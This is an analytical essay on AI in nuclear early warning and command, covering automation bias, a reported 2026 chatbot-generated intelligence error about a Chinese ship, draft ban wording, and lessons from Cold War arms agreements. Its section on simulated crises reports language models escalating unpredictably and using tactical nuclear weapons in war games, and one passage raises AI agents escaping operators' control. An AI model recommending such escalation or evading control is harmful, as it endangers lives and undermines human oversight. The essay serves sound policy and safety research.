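Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the Oko satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew the system was new, and ground radars had found nothing. He later admitted he had not been certain. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the warnings.

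Petrov's judgement depended on the information he had. He knew how many missiles the system had reported and what its weaknesses were, and he could check its warning against independent radars. The officer in the invented example had only a percentage, and by the time the radars could have contradicted it, the software had already given a reason for them to detect nothing. Putting Petrov in his place might therefore have made no difference.

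The case doesn't prove that people are better than software at judging warnings. Petrov could not launch anything himself, so his superiors might have stopped a war even if he had reported the alarm as real, as another officer might have done. A good program could also have flagged five missiles as an odd first strike, or identified the reflected sunlight. People cause false alarms too. In November 1979, a training exercise on the North American air defence command's computers appeared on its screens as a real Soviet attack.

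Some Chinese researchers expect AI to make such mistakes less likely. Saalman cites a 2018 Tsinghua University report arguing that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when they don't trust each other. A researcher at Dalian Maritime University made a similar argument about more reliable early warning in 2022. If they are right, a ban on all AI in warning systems could lead to a war that AI would have prevented.

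### Why a person may not catch the error

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, even when other evidence contradicts it. Su and colleagues describe the risk that officers will, over time, mistake a program's suggestions for their own judgement.

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in an experiment published in 1999. They asked students to fly a simulated aircraft while watching its gauges, and gave half of them a computer aid that usually, but not always, alerted them when something needed attention. The students knew that the gauges were always right. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who faced the same events without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65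 percent of the time.

Trained missile-warning officers might be more careful than students in a simulator because so much depends on their work. But the students could check the aid against a gauge in seconds, while an officer would need hours to check a summary of 400 intelligence reports. Shanahan expects time pressure, ambiguity and extreme stress to make people trust machines more.

So adding a person to the process doesn't always add a check. Suppose an officer rejects 90 percent of false warnings when he works from the original data, but only 35 percent when software has already labelled them as attacks. He would then let through six and a half times as many. The software would have to produce less than about a sixth as many false warnings just to keep the process as safe as before. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody outside the armed forces knows how often real officers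 overrule their systems.

### The Chinese ship

A recent case appears to show the same problem outside nuclear command. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) relays a CNN report of 18 September 2026, based on four anonymous sources. According to that report, American forces in the Middle East nearly boarded a Chinese vessel earlier in the year because they believed it was carrying components for nuclear weapons.

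Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* gives more details from CNN's account. The incident happened in the spring, during the war between the United States and Iran. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

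Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and learned how the analyst had produced it. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying. One source told CNN this was not the only such error since the tools began spreading through the government. Several sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without questioning them enough.

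The story is plausible but unconfirmed. These outlets all rely on CNN, as does *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China* (Menon, 2026). Neither the Pentagon nor the command involved has commented publicly. The claim that the report "almost started a war" also comes from a single source. Boarding a ship would have been a serious provocation, but China might have responded with only a protest.

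If the account is accurate, people were in charge throughout. An analyst asked the question and sent the report, commanders planned the operation, and no machine chose a target or gave an order, so a pledge of human control would have changed nothing. The ship report's standard format made a chatbot's guess look like any other intelligence. A rule that Shanahan proposed a year earlier might have helped if it had covered this kind of report. He wants American leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever someone uses generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options.

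The case also supports the other side, because human review worked. But the officials could check again before anyone boarded the ship, and a delay would have done little harm. In the missile example, a leader who waits for a second check may lose his silos.

### What language models do in simulated crises

There have been too few nuclear crises to train a specialised system on, so developers have to rely on language models, which are trained on general text. Su and colleagues report evidence from several studies and war games that these models can contribute to escalation or even nuclear use.

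One study they cite, a 2024 paper by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, put language models in charge of eight invented countries. The researchers tested five models separately, and each ran all eight countries, choosing from actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons.

In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published results from newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for use on or near a battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. None of the models chose to give in. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when a game had a deadline.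 This is worrying because anyone responding to a missile warning always faces a deadline.

These results are weak evidence of how often a model would advise a real president to use nuclear weapons. The models were playing leaders, and a model may treat a game as something to win. Twenty-one games is a small sample, and a different description of the crisis or list of options could change the results a lot. Armed forces would also use their own versions, with different instructions and training.

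The simulations also left out the officers and leaders who would read a model's advice. A more useful experiment would give experienced officers the same crisis with and without a model's recommendations, as Skitka and her colleagues did with their flight simulator, and compare their choices. Even a cautious model could do harm by leaving out the one report that cast doubt on the warning.

### The objection from states without nuclear weapons

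Some governments object to pledges of human control for a different reason. Su and colleagues report that officials from non-nuclear states have said in closed meetings that such pledges may legitimise human decisions to use nuclear weapons. A rule that a person must order a nuclear strike implies that there is an acceptable way to order one, even though the strike would kill just as many people as if a program had chosen it.

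This objection has already changed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, for which the United States was seeking support in 2023. The original draft promised human control over nuclear decisions, but Washington dropped the promise after the non-nuclear officials objected. According to Shanahan, the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

The nuclear-weapon states don't appear to have answered the objection directly. All five set out their general position in a joint statement of January 2022: nuclear weapons, for as long as they exist, should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression and prevent war. On that view, human control makes a legitimate deterrent safer. They could add that abolition is a long way off at best, and that an accident in the meantime would kill people in non-nuclear states too.

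The two sides can agree on a text without settling this argument. Resolution 80/23 demanded human control only until nuclear weapons are eliminated, and 118 states voted for it. Many non-nuclear governments will evidently accept a safety rule if the text states clearly that the rule doesn't endorse the weapons. But nuclear-armed governments dislike signing anything that treats their arsenals as temporary.

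### Three ways to write the ban

Supporters of a narrow ban can reply that it is only a first step. How good a step it is depends on the wording, as three possible drafts show:

- *Launch decision:* "No AI system shall decide to use nuclear weapons or order their use."
- *Decision and warning:* "No AI system shall decide on, order or recommend the use of nuclear weapons. No leader shall order a launch on warning until an officer has checked the warning against sensor data that no AI system has filtered."
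- *All critical information:* "People shall control every action critical to informing or executing a decision to use nuclear weapons, and shall check all AI output that reaches the leader against its original sources."

The last column of the table is a guess based on what governments have said and how they have voted.

| Draft | Effect on the 30-minute example | What it leaves out | Likely signatories among nuclear-armed states |
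| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch decision | None | Warning, intelligence summaries and recommended options | The United States, Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan; possibly Russia |
| Decision and warning | The leader hears that the radars have found nothing, and gets no ranked list of options from software | Intelligence summaries and reports from outside nuclear command | Perhaps Britain and France; the United States is doubtful |
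| All critical information | The leader would also learn of the missing report, if anyone could check in time | Little on paper | Probably none |

Russia might object even to the launch-decision draft, depending on how Perimetr works. General Karakayev said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because Russia's missile forces had not fully studied the AI they were introducing. Su and colleagues, who quote him, suggest a ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as an achievable early goal. Such a ban might have to cover every vehicle that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so that states couldn't evade it by calling a system conventional. Russia would probably object to this ban too, since it is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone.

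The decision-and-warning draft would let states keep AI in their warning systems if they also kept a separate channel for data that AI had not processed. Washington should find this easier to accept than a ban on AI in early warning. But the extra check takes time. A delay of two or three minutes might be tolerable in an attack that takes 30 minutes to arrive. Pakistan, which had 30 to 45 seconds to judge an Indian missile in 2025, could comply only by giving up the option to launch on warning. China would lose nothing if it really intends to wait until an attack has landed before launching, so its response to the draft would be evidence of whether it does. Negotiators would also have to decide what counts as AI, because all modern sensors use some software to separate signals from noise.

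The draft on all critical information resembles the 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France, but it would be binding and applies to everything that reaches the leader. It would be very hard to carry out, because checking 400 intelligence reports in 30 minutes leaves four and a half seconds for each. In practice, a state would have to stop using AI to summarise them. The draft's scope also depends on what counts as "critical". Before the incident with the Chinese ship, few people would have considered a special operations analyst's chatbot critical to anything nuclear.

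A launch-decision ban could still help with the wider problem, because governments would have to agree on what counts as an AI system and what counts as a decision, and every broader draft needs those definitions too. But governments that gave up nothing to sign the narrow text would have no obvious reason to give up more later, and they might claim that they had already dealt with the problem. Some experts whom Su and colleagues cite already say that pledges of human control offer "little more than an illusion of safety" without benchmarks and rules behind them. If the ban itself set a fixed date for talks on early warning, governments would find it harder to claim that the problem was dealt with.

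States can address much of the wider problem without a treaty. A state that launches on a false alarm will probably suffer retaliation, so it has good reason to fix its own warning system whatever its rivals do. Shanahan wants governments to trace how AI in ordinary military systems could influence nuclear decisions, to attack their own systems in tests, and to prepare people to step in quickly when software malfunctions. Washington could start immediately by requiring every intelligence report to state at the top whether a chatbot helped write it.

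## What nuclear agreements between enemies show

Between 1963 and 1988, governments that had nuclear weapons aimed at each other, or were close to building them, signed several narrow agreements to make a war or a disaster less likely. None settled the signatories' disputes, and most are still in force. They are the best available evidence of what kinds of promises enemies can keep, although none deals with software.

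| Agreement | Parties and relations | Promise | How a party can check | Record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hotline (1963) | United States and Soviet Union, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis | A direct line between leaders for emergencies | It can test the line | In use for decades, with three upgrades by 1988 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | The same two and the United Kingdom; France and China refused | No nuclear explosions in the air, in space or under water | Its own sensors pick up explosions from afar | The three stopped such tests, but underground tests leaked |
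| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | The superpowers, on opposite sides in Vietnam | No nuclear weapons in orbit | It cannot look inside a satellite | No known breach, but growing suspicion |
| Accidents Measures Agreement (1971) | The superpowers, during arms talks | Notice of accidents and of interference with warning systems | Mostly it cannot | Still in force; hard to judge |
| Rule on means of verification (1972) | The superpowers, in their first treaties limiting nuclear forces | No interference with the satellites and sensors that check those treaties | It can notice damage to its own equipment | No known attack on a satellite; disputes over concealment |
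| Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972) | The superpowers' navies, which shadowed each other | No dangerous manoeuvres or mock attacks | Crews see for themselves | Still in force |
| Non-attack agreement (1988) | India and Pakistan, after years of fearing raids | No action aimed at damaging nuclear installations | It would know if a site was hit | Lists exchanged every year since 1992; one reported accidental hit |

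### Calls and notices

The Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and experts from both sides met in Geneva four years later but reached no conclusive result. In July 1962 the Soviet Union suggested better communications between heads of government, but only as part of a plan for complete disarmament. The Cuban missile crisis that October made a direct line seem urgent. According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, the United States proposed a set of measures against accidental war in December that the two sides could adopt separately. They signed the hotline agreement the following June.

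The hotline began as a telegraph circuit with a radio backup. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), reproduced by FAS, requires each government to keep its own end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader. It does not require either government to answer a message or to tell the truth in one. Kennedy (1963) called the line "a limited but practical step forward". The United States used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to prevent a misunderstanding about its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean, and again during the war of 1973. According to War on the Rocks, President Obama also used it in October 2016 to warn President Putin about interference in the American election.

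The Accidents Measures Agreement requires more. Working groups attached to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) developed it, and both governments signed it in September 1971, eight months before they agreed on any limits on their missiles. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* gives the text. Each side must maintain its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, and must tell the other immediately about an unexplained incident that could involve a nuclear detonation. Each must also give advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its territory in the other's direction.

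Article 3 deals directly with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). A country must notify the other side at once if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or if there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications, provided the event could create a risk of nuclear war. This is the closest any of these agreements comes to the AI problem, but it only requires the affected country to report interference and doesn't ban it.

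The article also has a gap that matters for AI. In November 1979, a training exercise appeared on American screens as a Soviet attack. No sensor had picked up an unidentified object and nobody had interfered with the system, so Article 3, read literally, did not require notice. Article 5 covers other unexplained nuclear incidents, but it makes notice optional, since each party "may inform" the other. On the same reading, neither article would require notice if an AI program invented a missile attack by itself.

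Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the two governments have kept their promise to report incidents, because an incident that a government conceals usually stays secret. Launch notices are easier to judge, since the other side's satellites detect the launch anyway. A later agreement, reprinted in Russian Life (2009), reaffirmed the 1971 promises and routed launch notices through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. In 2013 the two governments extended the centres' work to cyber incidents.

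The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 bars ships from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's passing ships. Naval officers from both countries agreed to meet every year to review the agreement, so a captain's complaint could reach someone who understood ships without first becoming a diplomatic dispute. For AI, the equivalent would be a yearly meeting between the officers who run the warning networks.

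### A test ban without inspectors

Negotiators spent eight years on a nuclear test ban, much of it arguing about inspection. In October 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to President Eisenhower that no country could test a bomb in secret, so a ban needed no international controls. Eisenhower replied that disarmament without inspection would be a "mirage". In 1958 experts from both sides proposed at least 170 monitoring posts on land and ten on ships. They also thought inspectors would have to visit some sites, because an underground explosion can look like an earthquake. According to the U.S. State Department's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, the Soviet Union would accept no more than three visits a year, while the United States wanted at least seven.

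In July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed a nuclear test ban that left out underground tests, the only part that needed inspectors. Moscow had rejected the same idea from Britain and the United States a year earlier. This time the negotiators finished within ten days. The treaty bans tests in the air, in space and in the sea, where each side already trusted its own equipment to detect an explosion.

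They had also dropped the ban on underground tests, which would have restricted them most. By then the two superpowers had carried out more than 550 tests in the atmosphere, and they could continue their programmes underground. The Nuclear Museum quotes the historian Richard Rhodes, who says the treaty "did little to limit the superpower nuclear arms race", though he thinks it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

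That expense helps to explain why France and China stayed out. Both were still developing their arsenals, so the same terms would have restricted them more. France also insisted that it would continue testing until there was an agreement on nuclear disarmament. It tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980. The Pentagon secretly monitored the French tests to learn about the effects of nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive (2013), a research group that publishes declassified documents. State Department officials objected that this might count as participating in a forbidden test, but Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, overruled them.

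The three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere, but they did not keep the treaty perfectly. It forbids underground explosions that send "radioactive debris" across a border, and the negotiators never agreed whether debris meant only particles, as Moscow thought, or also gases, as Washington did. In January 1965 American monitors collected debris from a Soviet underground test in the Far East, and the Soviet ambassador denied that any had crossed the border. In December 1970 an American test called Baneberry sent a radioactive cloud 8,000 feet into the air, and Canada detected the particles.

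Each government complained privately and mostly kept the leaks out of the press. An American official described this in 1971 as a "gentlemen's agreement". The silence suited both sides, since publicity would have strengthened opposition to all nuclear testing. It probably helped the treaty last, but it also kept the public from learning how often the rule on debris was in doubt. A vague phrase such as "human control" could produce the same arguments, but nobody could settle them by sampling the air.

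### Weapons in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty forbids its members to put nuclear weapons in orbit, install them on the Moon or otherwise station them in space. It has no provision for inspecting satellites before launch. The superpowers could accept the risk of cheating in 1967 because orbit was a poor place for a bomb. A warhead in orbit passes over its target only at certain times, and its owner has much less control over it than over a missile in a silo.

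The Outer Space Treaty banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit, but its wording allowed something close to that. In the 1960s the Soviet Union tested a system designed to send a warhead into low orbit and bring it down before it completed a full circuit. The United States decided that the tests did not violate the treaty. A ban on AI launch decisions could be evaded in a similar way, for example with a system that fires unless an officer cancels the order.

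### Protecting the other side's sensors

Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* notes that researchers put a lot of work into checking the first SALT agreements without access to the other side's territory. They settled on "national technical means", the agreements' term for the satellites, radars and listening posts that a country runs itself. In May 1972 each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or use deliberate concealment to impede verification. A joint commission would consider any disputes.

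Neither superpower is known to have attacked the other's reconnaissance satellites. Each depended on its own, and an attack would have invited retaliation in kind. The promise not to conceal things was less successful, and Washington later accused Moscow of encrypting the radio data from its missile tests. The two sides also disputed things that nobody had hidden. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, begins its list of alleged Soviet violations with some new silos, which could have been either launch-control centres or extra missile launchers. Satellite photographs of a silo did not necessarily show what it was for.

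The rule's main weakness was that it depended on particular treaties. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, one of the two 1972 agreements, in 2002. The US-Russian treaty New START had its own version, which lapsed when the treaty expired in February 2026. A rule that protects warning systems would be safer in a separate agreement.

### Lists of places not to bomb

After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Pakistan received intelligence reports that India might do the same to its uranium enrichment plant. In 1983 Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would respond by attacking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) describes how the two governments moved from these threats to an agreement. Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi and President Zia-ul-Haq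 publicly promised in December 1985 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and diplomats took three rounds of talks to put the promise in writing. The main obstacle was that Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts, which India refused because it feared Pakistan would use it to bring in inspections.

The *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, has only three articles. Each country must refrain from "any action aimed at" destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations. These include reactors, enrichment plants and anywhere that holds nuclear fuel or large amounts of radioactive material, but not command posts or radars. On 1 January each year the two governments exchange lists of their installations with the latitude and longitude of each, but nobody checks that the lists are complete.

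Mehmood finds that the agreement ended fears of raids on nuclear sites and let both armed forces protect those sites with fewer defences. He disagrees with critics who dismiss it as symbolic and with those who fear that the lists could help an attacker. He also opposes extending it to cities and economic centres, because he thinks it has lasted by reassuring each side without weakening the threats that deter the other. The Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024) calls it the only agreement between the two countries that they have "unfailingly implemented".

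Both assessments came before the fighting of May 2025. The Tribune's *India, Pak uphold pact on not hitting each other's nuclear installations* concluded that both countries kept the agreement during the fighting too. The governments exchanged lists again on 1 January 2026, as Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (2026) confirms. This was the 35th exchange in a row, according to The Telegraph India's *India and Pakistan continue over 30-year practice of nuclear facility list exchange*.

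An account from August 2026 makes that conclusion less certain. General Anil Chauhan, India's most senior military officer during the fighting, said that an Indian weapon had probably hit Kirana Hills, which NDTV's *Low On Fuel, Indian Drone Inadvertently Hit Pak's Kirana Hills Nuke Facility* describes as a nuclear hub of Pakistan's armed forces. India had sent loitering munitions to look for radars around the nearby city of Sargodha. Chauhan said these weapons can search for about two hours, and one that finds no target "will come and hit somewhere". According to NDTV, the weapon was probably an Israeli-designed Harop.

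Chauhan said the munition "must have" hit one of the hills, so he seems to have inferred this afterwards. A retired Indian general, Dhruv Katoch, accepted that India had not meant to hit the site, but stressed that the strike was very accurate (IANS's *Experts react to ex-CDS Chauhan's remarks on Kirana Hills incident* (2026)). Accuracy proves little unless one knows the intended target. The two governments keep their lists confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether Kirana Hills is on Pakistan's list.

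Even if it is, India may not have broken the agreement. The text forbids actions "aimed at" nuclear installations, and on Chauhan's account nobody aimed at this one; the weapon ran out of time and came down. The agreement dates from 1988, when bombs that hit reactors had usually been dropped by pilots who could see their targets. It has no rule for a weapon that chooses its own target or fails to find one.

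### What separates the agreements that lasted

Four factors could explain why some of these agreements lasted: the other side can see a breach, obeying is only a small military disadvantage, both sides make the same promise, and only a few states have to agree. Two failures make a useful comparison: New START and the informal pause in nuclear testing that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union observed from late 1958 until 1961.

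| Case | Visible breaches? | Military cost | Same promise? | States that mattered | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hotline | Yes | None | Yes | 2 | Lasted |
| Testing pause, 1958–61 | Yes, except for some underground tests | High | Yes | 3, plus France outside | Collapsed |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Yes | Low for those who signed | Yes | 3, plus France and China outside | Lasted |
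| Ban on weapons in orbit | Hardly | Low in 1967, perhaps higher now | Yes | 2, later 3 | Lasted, now in doubt |
| Notice of accidents | Rarely | Almost none | Yes | 2 | Lasted |
| Rule on means of verification | Usually, to the owner | Low | Yes | 2 | Lasted until the treaties ended |
| Non-attack agreement | Yes | Low | Yes | 2 | Lasted |
| New START | Yes | Moderate | Yes | 2 | Suspended, then expired |

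Every row has the same promise and a small number of states, so neither feature can explain why some agreements lasted and others didn't, though both may still be necessary. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the Conference on Disarmament both discussed a worldwide ban on attacking nuclear facilities in the 1980s, without success, while India and Pakistan agreed to a ban between themselves. States outside an agreement can also put it at risk. In May 1961 Moscow warned that French tests might force it to resume its own. But the 1963 test ban treaty survived later atmospheric tests by France and China.

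Whether a ban lasts seems to depend most on how little military advantage each side gives up. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would end the testing pause, and it resumed testing two days later. Everyone could see the tests, but this did not prevent them. Two years later the same three governments agreed to a ban that let them test underground, and they kept it. The comparison is imperfect because the Cuban missile crisis came in between and a signed treaty is harder to leave than an informal pause. Still, the bans on orbiting weapons and the duty to report accidents lasted for decades although breaches were hard to see. This fits the two-state example, in which a government that gains nothing by cheating does not need to be watched.

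New START fits less well. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Only two states had to agree, their limits were equal, and a large breach would have been hard to hide. But inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired three years later.

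New START also differed from the agreements that lasted because it needed constant cooperation. Foreign inspectors had to enter military bases and officials had to exchange data throughout the year, so Russia could stop most of this cooperation by refusing visits. The parts that needed the least contact lasted longest. On the day Putin announced the suspension, Russia's Foreign Ministry said the country would keep to the treaty's numerical limits and continue giving notice of long-range missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. New START also had an end date, while the test ban and the 1971 agreement run indefinitely, so a government that wants to end either one has to publicly decide to leave.

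This weakens the prospects for some of the checks experts have suggested for AI, such as mock launch centres and inspections of key switches. These checks would need the same kind of regular access, but to even more secret places.

The 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit shows how a weapon can become more useful after states agree to ban it. There was little in orbit worth destroying in 1967. Armed forces now rely on satellites for communications, navigation and warning, the United States more than anyone, and one nuclear explosion in space could disable many of them. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which Russia denied. Even if the allegation is true, Russia has not yet broken the treaty, because members may build such a weapon as long as they don't put it in orbit.

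Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on the subject in April 2024, complaining that it did not cover other weapons in space. Later that year the General Assembly reaffirmed the ban by 167 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions. Russia voted against and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. The votes do not prove that Russia plans to break the treaty, just as its vote against Resolution 80/23 does not prove that it plans to automate a launch. But outsiders cannot look inside a Russian satellite to check whether it complies with the treaty.

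All of these comparisons probably make agreement look easier than it is, because people write histories of agreements that lasted, while failed negotiations leave much less to cite. The failures include the 1958 conference on surprise attack, the repeated attempts to ban all nuclear tests, and the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. China is similarly suspicious of American rules on AI. The negotiators of the successful agreements also tended to leave out whatever was hard, as they did with underground tests, so the survival of six narrow promises does not mean that six out of every seven proposals would last.

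### How much carries over to software

The hotline model applies almost completely to AI, because a message about an AI accident needs no new kind of diplomacy. The hotline's history also suggests that leaving "incident" undefined is not a serious fault in such a channel. Critics have complained about this omission in the AI channel that the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up in 2026. The American paper of December 1962 argued that listing every situation in which leaders might use the hotline was neither necessary nor desirable. The specific duties came eight years later, in the Accidents Measures Agreement.

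That agreement binds the United States and Russia but not China. A version for AI could keep Article 3 and add two duties: to report a false warning caused by a country's own software, and to report an AI agent that has escaped its operators' control and might have entered the other side's networks. Neither duty would require a government to explain how its software works. That matters because, according to a study by Jeffrey Ding that Hatz reviews, rivals need close technical cooperation and a lot of trust before they share complex safety technology. The 1971 agreement's weakness would remain, since a government embarrassed by its software could keep quiet.

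The rule on means of verification is the best model for a ban on attacking NC3. The owner of a radar or satellite will usually notice if it stops working, so the victim can check compliance without inspections. This advantage is smaller for cyberattacks, since an intruder can stay hidden in a network for months. The victim may also struggle to find out who was responsible, and proving that an AI system had acted without orders would be harder still. A ban on all interference would therefore be easier to check than a ban on *autonomous* interference, though governments would be less willing to accept it.

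The Indian and Pakistani lists suggest a way to define what is off limits. An early-warning radar is large and does not move, so a government would reveal little by listing its position. A communications network has no single position, and listing its computers would help an attacker. A first agreement might therefore cover listed radars and ground stations and leave networks for later.

The wording would also have to change, because a rule against actions "aimed at" a listed site would not cover autonomous weapons that went astray. Negotiators could instead ban weapons that choose their own targets from coming within a fixed distance of the site. If the distance were 20 kilometres and Kirana Hills were on the list, India would have broken the rule whatever it intended. But Chauhan said the hills were only 10 kilometres from Sargodha, where India was hunting for radars, so the rule would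 also have kept these weapons away from a target that India wanted to attack. Protecting a remote radar would restrict armed forces much less than protecting one beside an air base.

The test ban is a poor model for a ban on AI launch decisions because a change to a launch program produces nothing that anyone can measure from abroad, whereas a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive material that other countries can collect. Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to examine. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which was banned. Experts built a detector that told the missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable instrument can show whether a computer recommends a launch or orders one.

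The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is a closer parallel to a ban on AI launch decisions. Nobody could verify it reliably, but it lasted for more than half a century because hardly any government wanted to put weapons there. An AI ban could last for the same reason among governments that see no value in automating a launch. If one of them changed its mind, the ban would be at risk, and the others might have no way to find out.

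## Biological and chemical weapons: old bans and new AI risks

A ban on AI help with biological and chemical weapons would require less of most governments than a ban on AI launch decisions, because most have already renounced these weapons by treaty. The treaties are much less clear about how far a government must go to stop an AI model from helping someone else, such as a terrorist group or a lone attacker.

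Every government has reason to fear such people. In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people, and the FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory. A contagious disease could do far more damage than either attack, including in countries the attacker had no quarrel with. Chemical weapons don't spread across borders like this, so governments have less of a shared interest in stopping them.

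At the United Nations, too, governments agree much more easily about terrorists than about what other governments have done. In 2023 they adopted without a vote a text on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2023*. The United Nations reports that a new text on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention also passed without a vote in 2024. But that year's text on the Chemical Weapons Convention condemned the use of a toxic chemical against the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, as well as chemical attacks in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia and the United Kingdom. It passed by 161 votes to 9, with 15 abstentions, and China and Russia voted against it.

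### How the Soviet Union hid its programme

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were the depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention, the governments that keep its official text. As the treaty came into force, Soviet leaders were expanding their biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s they created Biopreparat, an officially civilian network of institutes and factories that also made real vaccines and medicines. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that tens of thousands of people worked on the programme.

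The cover worked because much of the activity looked legitimate from outside. A factory that grows bacteria for vaccines uses much the same tanks as one that grows them for weapons, so a satellite photograph proves little. The Soviet Union also kept factories ready to start production in a crisis, which reduced its need for large stockpiles that someone might find. Many employees knew only their own part of the work. The convention had no inspectors, so no outsider had the right to go inside and ask questions.

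An accident nearly exposed the programme. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from a weapons laboratory, but they couldn't investigate at the site, and some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. One of them, the biologist Matthew Meselson, went to the city with colleagues after the Soviet Union collapsed. They found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. They published their results in *Science* in 1994, 15 years after the leak.

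Former insiders revealed much more. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence. In January 1991 Soviet officials let American and British experts visit four Biopreparat sites but still denied everything. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Alibek left for the United States the same year.

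Russia, the United States and Britain then agreed to visit each other's biological sites. The visits stopped within a few years, after disputes over access to military laboratories. Foreign inspectors have never examined Russia's main military laboratories. The US State Department has said in recent compliance reports that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

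This history supports the sceptics' argument that outsiders cannot detect cheating, but it also shows how suspicion can lead states to cheat. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues believed the Americans still had a secret programme. He changed his mind only in late 1991, when he toured abandoned American weapons sites. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, suggested in 2000 that American double agents had encouraged this belief by passing false information to Moscow. If he is right, the deception helped persuade the Soviet Union to violate a treaty that the United States was following.

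Moscow also faced few consequences for cheating. After Sverdlovsk the United States accused it of violating the convention, but stayed in the convention and did not restart its own weapons programme. It was right not to restart it, because an American programme would have created new dangers without shrinking the Soviet one. But when the other parties to a ban don't want the banned weapons for themselves, they have no obvious way to punish a cheat in kind.

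### The protocol that failed in 2001

After the Soviet programme came to light, the convention's members tried to add inspections. Negotiations began in 1995, and by the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete draft of about 200 pages. It would have required members to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, and set up a new organisation to check the declarations by visiting some of these sites. The organisation could also have investigated if one member accused another of breaking the ban.

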